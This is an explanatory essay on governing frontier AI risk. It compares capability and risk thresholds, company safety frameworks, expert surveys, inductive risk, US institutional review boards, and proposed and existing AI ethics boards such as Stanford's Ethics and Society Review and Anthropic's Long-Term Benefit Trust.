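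Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds mainly measure whether harm is possible and often leave out outside factors, such as who wants to cause it. Such thresholds also work badly for some harms. For example, a recruitment model can discriminate against thousands of applicants without having any impressive new ability.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a more direct alternative, a risk threshold, which might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This compromise is sensible,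 because a company can test a model's abilities before release but can't count the criminals who might use it. It works only if the company first says what level of risk its capability thresholds are meant to prevent. They also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds.

Many developers instead look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Small increases can add up. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6. A fixed limit like the British 1 in 10,000 would eventually stop the increase.

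### How the companies scored

In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published its assessment of twelve companies' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

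One criterion was whether the company sought outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10%, for mentioning relevant research and information shared through industry forums. Stelling and colleagues describe the scores as almost universally zero and name no other exception, which implies that the other eleven companies scored zero and that no company earned credit for asking the public.

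None of the twelve stated a limit that combined the severity of a harm with its probability, as the aviation figure does. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a lower threshold for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but didn't set a tolerance for the risk of losing control of its models. It is hard to tell from these definitions which company would accept more risk.

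The scores measure written commitments, so a company that consults widely but doesn't mention it would still get zero. The standards used also come from industries much older than AI. SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored dates from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with a version that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so an updated assessment wouldn't necessarily give the company a higher score.

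### Who else could set the limit?

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures. One measure would immediately halt development or deployment if a model crossed red lines set by a third party. Between 51% and 78% agreed that this would effectively reduce risk, depending on the kind of harm. Uuk and colleagues asked only whether the measure would work, assuming competent regulators enforced it, so the survey does not show that experts want third parties to set the limits, as people sometimes say it does.

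In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked more directly who should set thresholds. They surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, and about 127 answered this part. The table gives average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
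| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts were less enthusiastic about hearing from the public (0.66) than from AI companies (1.12), even though conflicts of interest were among their greatest concerns (1.54). Some respondents doubted that the public had the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason to let virologists interpret a virology test, but a weaker one for ignoring people's views on how much danger they will accept.

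Representatives of the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed the same problem at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. In the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Choi and Rogers (2025) write that participants considered thresholds to be full of value judgements, which a precise number can hide. Participants wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to stay involved in setting thresholds. Some argued that AI was too new and too general for numerical thresholds like aviation's. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing its risk limits.

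A mixed panel is probably better than a company deciding alone, but these proposals leave open the hardest questions, which are how many seats the companies would get and what happens if the members can't agree. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends deliberation among many groups and calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, but a panel would still have to agree on what counts as safe enough.

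### The same estimate and a different decision

Suppose a patients' association and a city's emergency planners are advising on whether to release an AI model. They agree that it would speed up drug research enough to save 2 million lives, and that it carries a 1% chance of enabling a pandemic that would kill 100 million people. The expected number of deaths is therefore 1 million.

Both groups do the arithmetic correctly but weigh deaths differently. The patients count every life equally, and they want to release the model because it would save twice as many lives as it is expected to take. The planners think a single disaster on this scale is much worse than the same number of separate deaths. If they give each death in the pandemic five times the weight, the expected loss rises from 1 million to 5 million, which exceeds the 2 million lives saved, so they refuse.

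With weight w on deaths in the pandemic and probability p of its happening, each side favours release when

$$100 \times w \times p < 2$$

The patients (w = 1) will accept any probability below 2%, while the planners (w = 5) will accept only one below 0.4%.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Patients | Planners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | Release |
| 1% | Release | Refuse |
| 3% | Refuse | Refuse |

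More evidence could therefore end the dispute over this model without changing anyone's values. Both sides would release it if better tests lowered the estimate to 0.1%, but further testing wouldn't settle the dispute if the estimate stayed at 1%. Research would also help if the planners' extra weight rested on a factual belief, such as that so many deaths at once would bring down hospitals and food supplies and kill millions more. Epidemiologists and economists could study that belief, but they couldn't show that the planners are wrong to dread one enormous disaster more than many small ones.

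The planners' view has a precedent in Britain, where nuclear regulators apply a stricter limit, 1 in 100,000 a year, to accidents that would kill 100 people or more. Other people might refuse because they think nobody may impose even a small chance of disaster on those who had no say, and a lower estimate of the risk might not persuade them.

### How much evidence is enough?

This example assumes that experts can produce the 1% without making value judgements, which is also the hope behind the 1983 report's separation of risk assessment from risk management. The philosopher Richard Rudner had already attacked this idea in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision should depend on how bad it would be to be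 wrong, so people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

For an AI model, let M be the cost of clearing a dangerous model and F the cost of blocking a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, clearing it has an expected cost of pM and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Blocking is the better choice when

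$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If clearing a dangerous model and flagging a safe one are equally bad mistakes, a tester should call a model dangerous only when the probability that it is dangerous is above 50%. If clearing a dangerous model is 99 times worse, the threshold drops to 1%. A tester who writes "not dangerous" on a form has therefore made a judgment about how bad one mistake is compared with the other, perhaps without noticing.

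Scientific conventions can hide a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose researchers ask 100 beginners to attempt a laboratory task, and half of them have a model's help. Of the 50 with help, 15 succeed, compared with 10 of the 50 without it. This difference isn't significant by the usual statistical standard, so the researchers might report that the model gave no demonstrated help. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 7-point fall in the success rate to a 27-point rise. The usual standard guards mainly against false alarms, which makes sense for deciding which results a journal should publish. A regulator worried about a pandemic might prefer a standard that guards more against missing a real danger.

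Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists face these choices long before they reach a conclusion. To find out whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous raises the risk of overregulation, while calling it harmless raises the risk that people will be poisoned. Someone grading an AI model's answers to questions about viruses faces the same problem when an answer is half correct.

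Douglas argues that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but can never count as evidence. For example, an Anthropic employee may ask for stronger proof that a model is safe because a mistake could kill people, but may not treat the harm a delay would do to the share price as a reason to believe the model is safe.

Richard Jeffrey gave the standard reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr similarly thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk. Weather forecasters work this way when they announce a 30% chance of rain and let a farmer and a bride make different plans. This works because forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and over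 many days they can check whether it rains after about 30% of such forecasts.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts the hypothesis that the probability is correct. This matters little for weather, because the record shows whether to trust the forecasters, but it matters much more for catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose half of a panel put the risk from the patients' and planners' model at 3% and half at 0.38%, the estimates of extinction risk that AI experts and superforecasters, respectively, gave in the 2022 tournament. Both the patients and the planners would release the model at 0.38% and refuse at 3%, so the decision would depend entirely on whose estimate the panel reported. If the panel reported the average, 1.69%, the patients and the planners would disagree again.

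Experts can report the whole range and explain what each estimate assumes. The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging their statements until nobody could reasonably doubt them. Reporting a range is more honest than giving a single figure, and officials should ask for it. But the patients and the planners can't decide what to do from a range of 0.38% to 3% alone, and someone still has to decide which estimates are respectable enough to include. Leaving out an alarming estimate because only a few experts hold it can be reasonable or reckless, depending on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be the worse mistake.

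A public body could take over much of this judgement from the experts by deciding in advance how to treat uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies to include a safety margin when they apply their limits, and that companies' own thresholds often lack one. A legislature or a citizens' assembly could help choose the size of the margin, though testers would still have to grade the borderline answers. It could also decide whether a regulator must prove that a model is dangerous or the company must show that it gives beginners little help. Given the results of the trial with 100 beginners, the company could release its model under the first rule but not under the second, because those results can't rule out a 27-point rise.

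## How do ethics boards work in biomedical research, and how well?

Before a hospital can test a new drug on its patients, an ethics board has to decide whether the risk to them is acceptable. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) have made these decisions for about 50 years. Nobody has measured how much harm they prevent, and some scholars think they do more harm than good.

### Where the boards came from

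In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted German doctors of lethal experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Its judgment listed ten conditions for ethical research, now called the Nuremberg Code, the first of which was the subject's voluntary consent. The US Public Health Service was already violating that condition in Tuskegee, Alabama, where it had been recording the natural course of syphilis in hundreds of African American men since 1932. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men. The study continued until an Associated Press article exposed it in 1972.

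Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions applying for federal health research money to set up review boards. The act also created a commission to identify the ethical principles for such research. The commission's Belmont Report (1979) gave three. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those less able to do so, such as prisoners. Beneficence means minimising possible harm and maximising possible benefit. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that scientists don't experiment on a group just because its members are easy to reach.

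### A drug trial goes to the board

Suppose a company wants to test a new arthritis drug on 200 patients at a university hospital. The doctor in charge sends the IRB a protocol (a detailed plan of the trial) and the consent form that patients will sign. The next steps appear in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

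The board has at least five members of varied backgrounds, including at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other connection to the institution. Members can't review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. To review a trial of an experimental drug, a majority of the members must meet, including a non-scientist, but the member from outside the institution can be absent. A board of five could therefore meet with three members and approve the trial with two votes. If a study poses no more than minimal risk, a single experienced member can review it instead.

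The board first checks that the researchers have minimised the risks. If the patients already give blood at a monthly check-up, for example, the trial should use that sample where possible. The board then judges whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits to the patients and the importance of the knowledge the trial is expected to produce. It counts only the risks that the trial adds, not the side effects of a medicine that patients would be taking anyway. It must also check that the researchers will select patients fairly and keep their data confidential.

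Unlike aviation regulators, ethics boards have no numerical limit on risk to apply. The rules define minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine medical examinations. Above that level, each board decides for itself what risk is reasonable.

The consent form has to explain the trial, its foreseeable risks and benefits, and the patient's right to leave at any time. A trial like this needs both the patients' consent and the board's approval. The board can require changes, and it can reject a trial that fully informed volunteers would gladly join. The university's managers can cancel a trial the board has approved, but they can't overrule a rejection.

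After approval, the researchers must tell the board about planned changes and unexpected problems, and the board must review the trial again at least once a year. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the board to suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its conditions or if patients suffer unexpected serious harm. The board may not learn of these problems quickly. Of the 11 boards GAO interviewed, only six made routine visits to research sites or had their institution do so. The others relied more heavily on researchers and sponsors to report their own problems.

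### The harms a board should leave out

Under the US federal rule on weighing risks and benefits, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

If researchers want to interview people about how they spend their welfare benefits, for example, the board should consider whether a leaked interview could cost a participant her benefits. It should disregard the possibility that the published results might persuade legislators to cut everyone's benefits, even though that could hurt her just as much.

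The restriction keeps a few board members at one institution from blocking research because they dislike what others might do with the findings. They have no special ability to predict legislation, and nobody elected them to shape it. Without it, conservative and progressive boards might each block studies the other would allow.

This is a good reason to keep policy disputes out of the board's reviews, but the restriction also makes the weighing lopsided. The board counts the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, and that benefit usually comes from later uses that help people outside the study. Suppose a study of volunteers with flu could help both vaccine makers and someone designing a more contagious virus. The board may count the vaccine as a benefit, but it is supposed to ignore the risk that someone will make the virus.

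The rule therefore leaves the wider harms to other bodies. The FDA decides later whether the company can sell the arthritis drug. Funding agencies can refuse to pay for a line of research, Congress can prohibit it, and special committees review some work with altered genes. Whether anyone examines a study's long-range effects depends on its field and who is paying for it. A country that copied only the IRB for AI would have the same gap in its oversight of wider harms.

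### One study, 43 boards

When a study needs approval at several sites, researchers can check whether the boards agree. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports how boards handled one observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for a faster review by a single board member. Ten sites agreed to that, 31 insisted on a full board review, one exempted the study from review, and one rejected it as too risky.

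Local conditions can justify some differences, but they can hardly explain why boards judged the same study both exempt from review and too dangerous to allow. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants. Most of the other revisions concerned the wording of the consent form. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the team spent about 4,680 staff hours on the process.

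Boards don't always disagree this much. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* covers a low-risk study at 14 hospitals and universities, whose boards reached similar decisions in an average of 14 days. The organisers had given every site the same prepared materials, which probably helped. The sites still took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, so measuring only the board's review time can leave out much of the delay.

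Speed varies even within a university. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* examined 807 protocols and found that the median committee review time was 57 days at three slow committees and 28.5 days at the other twelve. More recent figures also vary between institutions. Mount Sinai's *Q1 January to March 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025) gives a median of 71 days for a new study that needed the full board. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) reports that 75% of full-board reviews finished within 41 days. This comparison is only rough because the two institutions may differ in their cases and how they count days.

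Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues (2005) found that ethics boards at American academic medical centres cost a median of about $742,000 a year to run. That is small compared with a large hospital's research budget, and the researchers' time and the delays probably cost more.

Using one board for a whole multi-site trial removes some of the duplication. In a trial of flu vaccines for heart patients, sites that accepted a central board's review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 for the others, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants to speed up science. But those sites reported higher costs at first, and some repeated parts of the review locally anyway. A single board would also have prevented the disagreements among the 43 clinics, but that board might have been the one that rejected the study.

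### What boards spend their time on

Charles Lidz and colleagues studied 104 protocol reviews by 20 boards at ten large medical institutions. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that the boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits. Some members may have made the comparison privately before the meeting, but this is the board's central judgement, and one would expect members to discuss it.

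Boards may also miss weak science, which matters because a trial that can't answer its question exposes patients to risk for nothing. *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes an analysis of written procedures and other guidance from 36 boards. Only 53% of these materials covered ways to reduce bias, and 10% mentioned controlling for other factors that could explain a result. But written guidance doesn't show what members notice in practice, and some institutions have a separate committee review the science.

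An ethics board can work on a consent form and still get it wrong, as happened in a trial with premature babies. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 American sites assigned babies to a lower or a higher range of oxygen levels, both within the accepted guidelines, to learn which better prevented an eye disease that can cause blindness. The lower range reduced the disease, but significantly more babies in that group died. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections, a federal regulator, found that the consent form approved at the lead site had failed to describe the foreseeable risks, including death. Many doctors and ethicists defended the researchers because both ranges were standard care and nobody had known which was safer. The results led paediatricians to change their guidelines, so the trial probably saved other babies' lives.

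### Commercial boards and the missing measure

Most American boards belong to universities or hospitals, but a company can also pay an independent one. GAO found that independent boards made up about 2% of the 2,300 boards in 2021 and reviewed 48% of research on experimental drugs, up from 25% in 2012. The pandemic had slowed university research, which may have inflated the 48% figure. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the independent boards' share, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in GAO's data.

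Several experts told GAO they worried that a board that depends on fees will want to please its clients. In 2009, GAO investigators had made up a medical device and sent a protocol for it to three independent boards. One approved it and later closed. Independent boards now try to protect their members from commercial pressure, for instance by forbidding them to own shares in the company.

University boards have conflicts of interest too, because their institutions want research money and prestige. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The lead researcher had a large financial interest in a company that stood to profit from the work and was also funding research at the university. IFP argues that an independent board would find it easier to refuse a powerful professor. That may be true, but such a board might be more reluctant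 to turn down a company that sends it dozens of trials a year.

Federal inspectors rarely check either kind of board. Between 2010 and 2021, the Office for Human Research Protections inspected an average of seven boards or institutions a year, under 1% of those it oversees. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year. When it found serious violations, they most often concerned inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Inspectors can check minutes and procedures far more easily than the quality of an ethical judgement, which gives boards a reason to concentrate on paperwork.

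GAO found that neither agency had ever assessed how well boards protect people. No validated measure exists, and a board's effect on protection is hard to separate from the researcher's or the sponsor's. The agencies have since consulted experts about possible measures, and GAO closed its recommendation on the subject even though they adopted no new measure. Academic research has a similar gap. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 198 papers on ethics review, only seven of which studied research participants.

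### Do the boards do more harm than good?

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that ethics boards do more harm than good. He thought that research rarely caused serious harm, and that boards without clear rules, precedents or appeals could not make consistently good decisions. Their incentives also push them towards caution. A board may be blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone will blame it for patients who die because a treatment arrived a year late.

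Schneider and Simon Whitney proposed estimating those deaths by counting the lives the treatment would have saved during the delay. IFP cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, led to several thousand deaths. The trial showed that aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug each reduced deaths substantially. The calculation assumes that doctors would have adopted the treatments correspondingly sooner. ISIS-2 was also unusually successful, and delaying a trial of a useless drug does far less harm. But the point about incentives holds even if the estimate is much too high.

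In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag argued that officials had written rules for medical experiments and extended them to the social sciences with little evidence of harm and little input from social scientists. Some boards asked historians to submit interview questions in advance or to destroy their recordings afterwards, which defeats the purpose of an archive. The duty to avoid harm also fits badly when a scholar interviews an official to expose his misconduct.

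Defenders of ethics review reply that talking to people can hurt them. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys observed men having sex in public toilets, traced some of them through their number plates, and later interviewed them at home under a pretext. If exposed, the men could have lost their jobs, their families or their freedom. Schrag's critics are right that such a study needs review, but that doesn't mean an oral history of a steelworks does. Federal agencies accepted part of Schrag's argument when they revised the rules in 2017, excluding oral history, journalism and biography and exempting more low-risk research.

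Board members also defend the system from experience. Sara Huston, a geneticist who sits on a board in Chicago, told Kusterbeck that she once objected to a study just before the vote because it looked mainly like a way for the institution to make money, and the board then opposed it. Thomas Harter, who chairs another board, described a proposed trial of a painkiller for shoulder pain after surgery. His reviewers found that earlier studies had already answered the question, and the board delayed its vote until the researchers could explain what theirs would add. These examples show that boards can catch real problems, but not how often they do or whether a good colleague would have caught the same ones.

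Defenders can also argue that the main benefit of review is deterrence, which is hard to see. Researchers who know a board will read their protocol may never propose a dangerous study, so a low rate of harm could be a sign that review works. Schneider can answer that research might have been fairly safe without review. Without a comparison group, the low rate of harm is consistent with both views.

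Other critics would keep the boards but change them. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist who interviewed 46 board leaders, members and administrators for *The Ethics Police?* (2015), also found inconsistent decisions but favoured more openness. IFP wants academic researchers to be free to choose among approved boards, so that slow ones would lose business. That would probably reduce delays. But researchers can see how fast a board works, not how well it protects patients, so competition would mainly reward speed until somebody finds a way to measure protection.

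A board is most clearly worth keeping for something like the arthritis trial. The protocol is fixed, earlier studies provide evidence about side effects, and the 200 people can learn about the risk and refuse it. The board can decide whether the study may expose them to that risk, and it can withdraw its permission if the risk turns out to be greater than expected. It doesn't decide whether the drug should go on sale or whether anyone should pursue that kind of research.

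## Could such a board govern AI research and release?

Medical review boards don't decide whether a line of research is worth pursuing or whether its product should go on sale. Both questions are central to the argument over frontier AI, so an AI ethics board would need a wider remit. Academics have designed several such boards since 2019, and AI companies have set up others. Stanford University's has the best-documented record, and its reviewers noticed problems that researchers had missed. They could also delay a grant, while most company boards have had no comparable power.

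### Three designs and what became of them

Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, drew more on the biosafety committees that review experiments with altered genes than on the IRB. Those committees use four risk groups for organisms and toxins, and review the most dangerous most strictly. Jordan proposed four similar groups for AI. The first would include a program that adjusts a video game to its player, and its developers would only have to notify the committee. The second would include diagnostic software that might leave doctors worse at diagnosing without it. The third would cover systems that could significantly interfere with people's decisions or sense of self, and the fourth would cover systems that could escape human control. Projects in the third and fourth groups would also go to a federal committee.

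Each local committee would have at least seven members, including one from outside the institution. As AI became more capable, another member would speak for the AI systems, as vets do for laboratory animals. The committee would judge the risks of particular projects and stay out of disputes about the overall value of AI research.

Jordan's example for the third group was a machine that bonds emotionally with people, as in the film *A.I.* Companion chatbots would plausibly belong in that group now, so her scheme might have sent them to the federal committee before teenagers could use them. The scheme would work less well for frontier models. Biologists can usually assign a known virus to a risk group based on past outbreaks, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

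Congress has not created the federal committee. In April 2019, six months before Jordan published, the National Institutes of Health body she took as a model lost its role in reviewing individual projects. Biology has since moved towards reviewing wider harms. In May 2025 an executive order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. According to *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, 2025), the order gave local biosafety committees a central part in identifying work with significant consequences for society. The federal boards that previously reviewed such research included a bioethicist. Drawing on experience of those boards, Delarosa and colleagues want several layers of review. This seems wise because an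 expert in laboratory containment may be no better than anyone else at predicting social consequences.

Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI-driven health research*, asked whether existing IRBs could oversee health research that uses AI. They wanted risk and uncertainty to trigger a review, whether or not a project meets the legal definition of research. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* describes a widely used program that was meant to find patients with complex health needs but underestimated the needs of Black patients. It had no IRB oversight because hospitals used it to manage cases, which doesn't count as research.

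Friesen and colleagues also wanted boards to have clear authority and to make decisions openly. Friesen told Relias Media that many of the technology industry's new boards were advisory, internal and hidden from public view. The legal definition of research still determines what American boards review, and changing that would take new regulation. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* found that most of the Tanzanian committees it studied relied on national guidelines that left some AI problems to members' own judgement.

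The third design dealt with release. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a board for foundation models, large models that other people can adapt to many tasks. They objected to each developer setting its release policy alone. Under their plan, a developer would announce which models it was willing to share, and outside researchers would apply with a short proposal and a statement of possible harms. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess each application. The developer would make the final decision after receiving the board's recommendation, and other people could see if it rejected that advice.

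The plan covered only research access, not commercial products. The board doesn't appear to have started work, and it soon became less useful. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model after approving them individually. Somebody leaked the model online within about a week, and Meta let almost anyone download the next version. Once copies are circulating, a board can't control who has the model by reviewing applicants.

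### Stanford's condition for a grant

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, set up in 2020, considers a project's effects on society, on groups within it and on the rest of the world, which an IRB leaves out. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must submit a statement, usually about a page long, on the harms their project might cause and how they will reduce them. The funding institute first selects proposals on merit. Two academics from different fields then read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5, and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and can ask for changes. The researchers receive no money until the process is complete, but the institute makes the final decision.

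The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond further, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the small projects, reviewers raised a problem that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

Of the 23 project leaders who answered a survey, 58% said the review process had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those the panel hadn't asked for revisions would repeat it only if required. The effect looked smaller in interviews with 16 researchers. Four could name a specific change, including one who was rethinking a whole project around privacy, and five said the review had changed nothing. One engineering researcher described a team spending two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to look careless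 to the panel.

Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and interviewed people only after the review. Some researchers had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The survey is decent evidence that the process made people think, but nobody measured whether the finished projects did less harm.

Some of the promised safeguards were also weak. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. An oppressive employer could use them to monitor staff. After two rounds of discussion, the researchers promised to explain the importance of their privacy protections in every paper they published. The panel accepted this, but an employer could copy the sensor and ignore the explanation.

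The review worked better for a program designed to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. An IRB would probably not have examined it, since it needed no human subjects. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the program to find poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel urged them to do more. They then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for further help. The panel began work on guidance about the misuse of AI in biomedicine, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that gives the grants.

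By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Reviewers or researchers had identified a risk of bias in 80% of projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* still required the statement. Stanford (2023) said that several major technology companies were using the review as a model.

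Identifying a risk is easier than deciding whether to take it. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped in judging whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. The organisers want panel members to act as coaches and recommend rejection only as a last resort, which probably explains both the researchers' goodwill and the lack of rejections.

Other reviewers see a project too late to coach the researchers. Major AI conferences now flag papers for ethical review, and in 2021 one of them, NeurIPS, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). This review comes after the researchers have built the system, and a rejected author can still post the paper online.

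Stanford's method depends on researchers wanting the grant money. The average proposal was worth only about $400,000, and a frontier developer doesn't need a university grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest companies could tie a review to something else teams compete for, such as permission to hire. At a frontier developer, computing power would be the obvious choice. If a project needed the board's approval before getting a large share of the company's chips, the board could influence capability decisions early, but the company would have to give the board that power.

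### What happened to the companies' boards

A company that sets up an ethics board has to decide whether to put it inside or outside the company. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask for information, but their managers can fire them. Outsiders can speak more freely but may see only what the company sends them. The company also has to decide who appoints the members, who pays them, and whether it must follow their decisions.

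| Board | Who chooses its members | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Google's external advisory council (2019) | Google | Nothing; it could only advise |
| Axon's ethics board (2018–2022) | Axon at first | Nothing; it could only advise |
| DeepMind's internal review committee | DeepMind | It recommends whether and how to proceed |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta helped choose the first members; the board chooses new ones | Whether individual posts stay up |
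| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic chose the first trustees; trustees choose their successors | Who fills a majority of seats on the board of directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's directors | Whether to delay a release |

Google dissolved its council after little more than a week, before its first meeting. The members included Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against James, largely because of her views on transgender people, and the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti had resigned. Choosing members with different political views was defensible, since the council was supposed to consider effects on all of society. But Google had announced the names without first winning its staff's trust, and the council had no work to point to when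 employees objected.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, got several years of useful advice from its ethics board. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 most of the members voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools, without consulting the board about that plan. Nine members resigned. Axon paused the project, so the resignations and public criticism had some effect, but the company had lost most of its advisers.

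DeepMind's committee had an easier relationship with the company, partly because it was internal. In 2021 DeepMind carefully reviewed how to release AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It consulted more than 30 outside experts, including biosecurity specialists, and then published the code and a free database of predictions. With AlphaFold 3 in 2024 it consulted more than 50, but at first it withheld the code and offered scientists only a website with limits on its use. Many protested that they couldn't check the results, and DeepMind gave academics the code about six months later. Because a sister company was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, outsiders can't tell how far safety, rather than profit, explained the restrictions.

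Meta's Oversight Board has more formal independence. Meta funds it through a trust, several years in advance, and has agreed to obey its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticised it for announcing the change hastily. A board with the same powers over AI might be able to correct a chatbot's answer but not change the policy that produced it. The Oversight Board has no authority from Meta over which models the company trains or releases.

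Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect and remove a majority of the board. In late 2023 they chose only one director of five, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the directors it elects could. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

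*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL, adds that the trust's control exempts Anthropic from the stock exchange's usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. This makes the arrangement less independent, though the trustees still decide whom to elect to their own seats.

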